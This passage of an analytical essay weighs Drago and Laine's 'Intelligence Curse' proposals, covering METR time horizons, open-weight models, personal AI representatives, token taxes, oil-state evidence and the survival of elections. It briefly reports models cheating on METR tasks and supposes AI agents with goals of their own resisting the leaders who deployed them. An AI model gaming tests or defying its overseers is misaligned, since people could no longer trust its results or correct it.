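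Another commenter thought the race depended much less on such choices, given how far developers had scaled up computing power. The commenter estimated that more than 99 percent of AI's value comes from full automation, because real work is full of unusual cases. In the commenter's view, an AI that could replace a person would almost always be worth much more than a person and an AI working together.

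If that is right, tools that complement workers will lose in the market once AI can replace those workers. Until then, the tools compete with agents that still make mistakes, and may win. Greenblatt's point about incentives is convincing for coding tools, which attract plenty of money. It is weaker for products that keep a small firm's data away from AI companies, because those companies have no reason to build them.

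### How long people and AI will work together

Drago and Laine expected the period of joint work to last at least a few years. They relied partly on METR, a nonprofit that estimates how long a software task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time the task takes people. METR calls this length the AI's time horizon. They wrote that AI would take almost seven years to reach a one-month horizon at 80 percent reliability if the trend of early 2025 continued, but that breakthroughs would very likely shorten this.

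Progress has been much faster than that trend. On 6 October 2026, the longest 80 percent horizon in METR's data was about 3.1 hours, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from April, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that horizons have been doubling every four months. At that rate, the 80 percent horizon would reach a working month of 160 hours in early 2028 and a calendar month of 730 hours in late 2028. Counting from the essay's publication, either date would come in roughly half the time Drago and Laine estimated.

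Specialists have made the same mistake. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest 50 percent horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt "much too conservative".

The trend is more certain than the exact time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data in several ways, and none changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. A systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but at the current pace that would move the 2028 dates by only about five months.

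However, the same proportional increase in task length does not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Cheating by models also makes time horizons hard to estimate. METR (2026) estimated the 50 percent horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and considered neither figure robust. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

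Drago and Laine also predicted that AI would take longer to master vague work that requires a lot of context, because developers would struggle to create training for it. This prediction has held up better. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its test tasks are cleaner than most paid work and need little background knowledge. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that AI can do an experienced professional's daily work, and the software trend does not show when such jobs will be automated.

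Drago and Laine also hoped that AI companies would find it more profitable to sell AI for ordinary work than to spend their computing power on automating AI research. According to Newsroom America, a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, selling AI widely has not kept companies from using it to speed up their own research.

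### Open-weight models and outside fine-tuning

Greenblatt doubted that open-weight models could compete with those of the big AI companies. He also thought that forcing companies to publish highly capable models would be difficult, and very dangerous because it could help people make biological weapons and speed up AI development more than anyone could handle.

In December 2026, the best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind the leading public models. The leading companies also have stronger, unreleased models. If time horizons double every four months, a model six months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long. Such a model can still keep prices down for everyday work, as Drago and Laine hope, but a firm that relies on it will struggle to compete at the frontier.

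Greenblatt's alternative is mandatory interoperability. AI companies would have to let outsiders fine-tune their models in depth, without necessarily publishing the weights. Independent inspectors would check the access, or secure third parties would host the models. Many firms could then compete to offer versions that serve users better, much as several web browsers run on Google's Chromium software. Safeguards would still block help with biological weapons, but the AI companies could not use their terms of service to control customers' other uses.

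Laine called this a great idea. Another commenter objected that AI companies draw their power from their profits and from having better AI than the public, and that access to fine-tuning removes neither advantage. Someone suggested in reply that outside firms could capture some of the profits and drive prices down. To narrow the gap in capability, Greenblatt wants companies to release new models more often. Together with transparency and public demonstrations, this would also show people what AI can do while they still have the power to bargain over its use. But frequent releases leave less time for safety testing, which could work against the program's first aim of preventing catastrophes.

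### An AI for each person

For the later stage, Drago and Laine propose alignment to the user, which means training an AI on one person's goals, judgment and knowledge. Most alignment work aims at general human values or a company's policy, and relies on the model following instructions to serve each user. Drago and Laine think an AI that acts for someone throughout their economic life needs much more detailed information about that person. Each AI would earn income for its user, and the state would tax the user rather than the AI, so public revenue would continue to depend on people.

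The income is the least secure part of this plan. Customers would choose one person's AI over a generic one only if that person's judgment improved the result, but this stage begins as human judgment is losing its economic value. Someone whose judgment added nothing could still live off their property, so the plan depends on how much property most people owned by then.

Drago and Laine also want governments to keep humans in charge by banning AI systems from owning assets or shares, sitting on company boards or holding top executive jobs. They admit that this sounds silly now, but they want the principle in place before companies are tempted to give these roles to AI. The ban would still allow a few people to own everything, and a director could comply with it while approving everything an AI recommended.

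Thinking Machines, which Drago and Laine's company Workshop Labs joined, shares their goal. It wants users to train their values into a model's weights, because instructions change only the model's surface behavior, not its deeper habits. It also warns that any single place where AI's values are decided "becomes a locus of power to be captured".

Building such AI takes a lot of capital. Nvidia has made a significant investment in Thinking Machines, and the two companies plan to deploy at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems. According to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026), the announcement emphasized tools that work directly with people over full automation. Two founders who wanted to move power away from the big laboratories have joined a company building on a scale similar to theirs. Its customers will gain independence only if they can own the models they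 train and take them elsewhere, rather than renting them from a new supplier.

Greenblatt also supports personal AI representatives, and thinks they would mostly solve the problem if they arrived before people lost power. A representative could invest its user's savings as skillfully as anyone else's savings were invested. It could also warn its user when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of their government.

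Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, replies that states and companies would have AI representatives too, and could afford better ones. Someone who sues a large company today may face better lawyers, but can sometimes outwit them because they are human. A cheap personal AI would probably lose to a company's best model running on far more computing power. The company's AIs could also share information and follow one plan, while millions of personal AIs with different goals would struggle to coordinate. Kulveit is not certain of this. He wants a theory of how agents of unequal ability bargain, but his research group had to cut nearly all its experiments on the question for lack of funding.

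A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that while AI still depends on its user's skill, companies and governments with expert staff will use it better than ordinary people can. By the time skill no longer matters, the commenter added, most people will have lost their economic value and will have little to bargain with. Another commenter replied that rival parties and companies with capable AI would resist one another's attempts to rewrite the rules, which would leave room for coalitions.

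Those coalitions would still need a reason to include people who had nothing to sell, and in a working democracy voters give them one. Kulveit expects personal AIs to help a little, but his best guess is that people will also need "something like a state, aligned with empowering its citizens".

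## Democratize: keeping institutions answerable to people

Drago and Laine's third proposal concerns the state, which Kulveit thinks people will need even if everyone has a capable AI. They argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that institutions need more careful design as AI makes them stronger by automating surveillance, decisions and enforcement. A government must also adopt any policy that moves AI's benefits toward ordinary people, and a corrupt or deadlocked one may never do so. Drago and Laine expect autocracies that replace labor with AI to succumb to the curse. In their chapter on the resource curse, they call democracy "likely a necessary precondition" for breaking it.

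### Tools for representation and trust

Some of the tools would help officials learn what people want. A digital advocate is an AI that can accurately represent one person's views, and a personal AI representative could fill this role. A minister drafting a housing bill could put its terms to a million advocates and learn who objects and why. Other software could gather written opinions from large numbers of people and summarize them in more detail than a poll allows. Drago and Laine cite Talk to the City, a project of the AI Objectives Institute, as an early example. Such tools help politicians who already want to serve voters, but they don't give other politicians a new reason to do so, and a government could use them to find its opponents.

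As AI makes impersonation easy, websites and benefits offices will need to distinguish people from programs. World Network, formerly Worldcoin, gives people an anonymous token after a biometric check, so they can prove they are human without handing over the biometric data. The token shows that an account belongs to a person, but that person could still let an AI write every post.

An AI auditor would let someone verify a claim about secret records without seeing them. Two governments could agree on an auditing program, perhaps just a written instruction to a language model, and run it on each other's weapons records. If technical safeguards proved that the agreed program had run and kept the records private, each side would see only the verdict. The weakness is that a government could leave some missiles off the records it submits.

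Drago and Laine also want AI to serve as a neutral adviser, because a language model trained on humanity's collected texts has no personal agenda. But when they argue for aligning AI to its user, they warn that developers will by default align models to a corporate statement or a political compromise. The two positions are hard to reconcile, since an adviser with a company's values would not be neutral, even if it sounded fair.

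Tracking government activity would do more to change incentives. An AI could read lobbying records and drafts of a bill, then show which companies lobbied for it and which changes they probably wanted. This would make corruption riskier for politicians, provided voters or courts could still punish them. AI could also negotiate contracts that would otherwise be too slow and expensive to arrange because they involve so many parties, such as one between a thousand tenants and their landlord. It could enforce some contracts as well, for example by releasing a contractor's payment once it judged the work satisfactory. Drago and Laine suggest improving public debate by expanding fact-checking by users, as in X's Community Notes, and by building AI that fetches information from addictive platforms so people do not have to visit them.

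Antoine Vergne thinks the list omits a whole field of democratic reform. In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, he argues that elections are too slow for AI and too open to lobbying. He proposes standing citizens' assemblies with members chosen by lot. Separate panels would handle AI safety, the economic transition and rights, and another would settle conflicts between these panels. Members would use open-source language models to translate evidence and find counterarguments. His main precedent is France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, in which 150 people met over seven weekends in 2019 and 2020 and produced 149 proposals. Vergne says more than 60 percent of the proposals are now policy.

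Choosing assembly members by lot has an advantage over campaign finance reform, because it leaves no candidates for donors to fund. It does less to speed up decisions. The French convention met for only a few weekends, but they were spread across two calendar years, and its proposals then went to the government and parliament. An assembly also has only the powers that other institutions give it, so those institutions could easily ignore it if they stopped needing citizens.

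### Laws, public ownership and taxes

Drago and Laine discuss legal reforms only briefly. They ask for campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws and a more competent, less bloated bureaucracy. They also want faster courts and legislatures, because a president or prime minister with AI could act before either had time to object and become "the sole and unchecked arbiter". They do not explain how to get these laws past the politicians who benefit from the current ones.

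Drago and Laine propose a sovereign wealth fund for a future in which many people cannot earn a living. The fund would own part of highly automated companies and be required to pay citizens a set percentage. Another option is a constitution that requires the government to meet basic needs. Either would give people money to spend, which would keep consumer businesses open and let some people start their own.

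Norway's oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, so paying out 3 percent a year would give each person about $9,000. An American fund of the same size per person would need about $100 trillion, more than three times the country's annual output. The United States could build such a fund only if AI companies became enormously valuable and the public acquired shares in them early. Owning shares has an advantage over taxing profits, because a fund gains from a company's growth even when the company reinvests everything it earns.

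Taxes on work could not fill the gap. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that labor taxes can raise, as a share of output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε is an elasticity that governs how much work remains to tax. If ε is 1 and labor earns 60 percent of income, labor taxes can raise at most 37.5 percent of output. If labor earns 10 percent, the limit falls to about 9 percent.

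Irwin and colleagues therefore want researchers to study a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and companies use to bill customers. At a 10 percent rate, an AI company would owe 10 cents on each dollar of tokens it sold. The country where people use the AI would collect the tax, even if the data center were abroad. Cloud companies would check the reported token counts from outside the model, fall back on a standard rate if that failed, and inspect the system itself as a last resort. Irwin and colleagues urge governments to pass such a tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens.

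The timing is sensible, but the tax would miss some uses of AI. To avoid discouraging investment, it would cover only final consumption and exempt AI that one business sells to another. A company that replaced its staff with AI agents could therefore owe nothing on them. If the economy came to consist mostly of firms trading with each other, as Drago and Laine fear, the tax would raise little. People who ran open-weight models on their own hardware would also be hard to tax, so the tax would work less well the more the program succeeded in diffusing AI. Irwin and colleagues list self-hosted models among the problems still to solve.

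Drago and Laine's warning sign has the same difficulties. It is a shift in state revenue toward AI companies from the 2022 baseline, when corporate taxes averaged 11.5 percent of revenue in OECD countries. The baseline covers all companies, so it does not isolate AI. The corporate tax share could rise because a government taxed profits more heavily to pay for schools, which would be the opposite of the curse. It could also stay low while wages collapsed, if AI companies reinvested their income or moved profits abroad. A falling share of revenue from labor taxes would be a more direct sign that a state no longer relied on its people's work.

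### What oil states show

Drago and Laine use Norway to show that good institutions can beat the resource curse. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who doubts other countries can easily copy Norway. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with working courts, an active press and little corruption. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has vast mineral wealth, yet nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

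In the forum discussion of the series, one reader objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove anything about institutions. Drago answered by citing three scholars on how revenue shapes a state. Terry Karl argues that countries that depend on the same export develop similar states, unless they had already built strong ones. Frederick Cooper compares oil to a tap that needs few workers, so whoever controls it collects the money. Miguel Centeno describes how income from guano, a natural fertilizer, let nineteenth-century Peru abolish other taxes and borrow heavily without modernizing its tax system. These accounts offer a mechanism by which resource revenue could shape institutions, and Karl's exception fits Norway. But they don't answer the objection, because answering it would require comparing countries that were alike before the resource arrived.

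Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, attempted such a comparison. For each oil country they built a "synthetic" twin, a weighted average of countries without the oil shock that matched its earlier democracy score and economy as closely as possible. India's twin was 52 percent Japan, 43 percent Costa Rica and 5 percent Nepal. The estimated effect in year *t* is the gap between the country and its twin:

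effect(t) = Y(t) − Σ wᵢYᵢ(t)

Y is the country's democracy score, Yᵢ is the score of comparison country *i*, and wᵢ is its weight. Masi and Ricciuti started with 15 developing countries and dropped three whose twins matched them poorly. In the remaining 12, democracy scores were on average 8 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. India and Colombia, the only two with high scores beforehand, showed no significant change.

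Drago and Laine cite this result as evidence that established democracies are safe, but two countries are limited evidence for that claim, and Norway was not in the sample. Masi and Ricciuti also mainly measured what happened after the rate of oil discovery peaked, not after countries discovered oil, as Drago and Laine describe it. They suggest that rulers then tightened their control because the oil was starting to run out. Drago and Laine expect AI to keep growing, so that explanation would not apply to AI.

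Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) found that oil does not promote dictatorship over the long run. Political scientists who reexamined their data and models replied that this holds only until the 1970s. They found that oil wealth has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980, because governments in developing countries began to capture profits that had previously gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the curse depends on who receives the money, which supports Drago and Laine's concern about who owns AI.

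Oil can also make people better off while weakening their control over government. Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, studied countries that were not resource-rich until they made major discoveries after 1950. Income per person rose and stayed higher, education improved and fewer infants died, but democratic institutions weakened.

Living standards can differ widely between autocracies with similar resource income. In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Irwin and colleagues are therefore wrong to include Oman among oil states where most citizens live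 in abject poverty.

Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to its rulers' fear of an organized movement that wanted to overthrow them. The rulers used welfare to draw away the movement's supporters. Eibl and Hertog then tested the idea on oil-rich and oil-poor states around the world. In oil states that faced such a threat, secondary school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years than in those that did not. Separatist movements had no such effect, and neither did threats to governments without oil.

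Drago and Laine object that a regime could return to repression once the threat had passed. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare systems to last, partly because cutting them would give opponents a cause to rally around, but this assumes that rulers still have reason to fear their opponents. The stronger objection is Drago and Laine's expectation that AI will make revolt hopeless, because rulers would then no longer face the threat that led them to provide welfare.

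### Whether votes hold without work

In the social-contract chapter, Drago and Laine argue that citizens can remove their leaders because leaders cannot have an economy or an army without them. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reaches a similar view after reviewing research on why democracies arose. Industrial elites needed educated workers, and states needed soldiers willing to risk their lives. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Automating work and war would remove both needs, and AI could also help dictators process the amount of information that overwhelmed Soviet planners.

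Von Knebel's conclusion partly reflects his choice of cases, since he set aside revolutions and concentrated on transitions that rulers led or assisted. Such cases are likely to show rulers acting in their own interest. He also acknowledges that modern democracy is too young to provide large samples. The vote may also survive for reasons other than those that led elites to grant it.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib are much more confident in elections. Their *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026) responds to *Gradual Disempowerment* and does not cite Drago and Laine, but it challenges the comparison with rentier states that both accounts rely on.

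Drago and Laine draw on selectorate theory, which explains a leader's spending by the size of the "winning coalition" needed to stay in power. Suppose a network of clinics costs $100 million and is worth $100 to each citizen. A dictator who needs 10,000 supporters can skip the clinics and give each supporter $100, which costs $1 million. A president who needs five million votes would have to hand out $500 million, so building the clinics is cheaper, whether or not the voters have jobs.

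This is a good answer to the claim that a state stops serving people once it stops taxing their work. But it assumes the coalition will stay large. A leader who could stay in power with fewer supporters would save a lot of money, so something has to stop leaders from shrinking the coalition.

Goldstein and Salib find this protection in a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites grant the vote to make their promises believable. Suppose the rich offer the poor $10 billion a year for 20 years, but the poor can credibly threaten revolt in only one year out of ten. If the poor expect payment only when they are dangerous, the offer is worth about $29 billion to them, and they will revolt if they expect to gain $80 billion by doing so. The vote lets them collect the full $200 billion, so they accept it and don't revolt. The rich could then take the vote back only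 with broad consent or through a coup.

The dispute therefore depends on how AI would affect coups and revolts. Drago and Laine assume that it will make a coup easier and a revolt hopeless. Goldstein and Salib think the balance could go either way, because new technology might give ordinary citizens cheap and powerful weapons, and AI agents with goals of their own might resist the leaders who deployed them. But the spread of weapons of mass destruction is among the dangers that the first part of the program is meant to prevent, and AI agents that defied their leaders might bargain only for themselves. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main force behind modern democracy, which weakens the model as an account of history.

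Goldstein and Salib have a stronger argument about revenue. They point out that the economist Hazem Beblawi, whose work *Gradual Disempowerment* cites, defined a rentier state by income from abroad that only a few people help to collect. A country that taxed AI systems owned by its citizens would still need those citizens to pay, and they could threaten to shut production down. This leverage protects the public only if many people own AI. If one company owned it all, they expect that voters would tax, regulate or even expropriate that company, since its owners would be a tiny minority. That would be easy in a working democracy, but much harder if the company's systems also ran the police and the army.

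Elections can thus protect people who have no economic value, as long as no leader can safely cancel the elections. Drago and Laine's list of democratic reforms doesn't cover who commands AI soldiers and police, or whether those systems would refuse an illegal order. Faster courts would not help much against a government that could ignore their rulings.

Nobody knows whether elections would remain effective after labor lost its value, so reforms that depend on voters have their best chance now, while employers and governments still need those voters' work.
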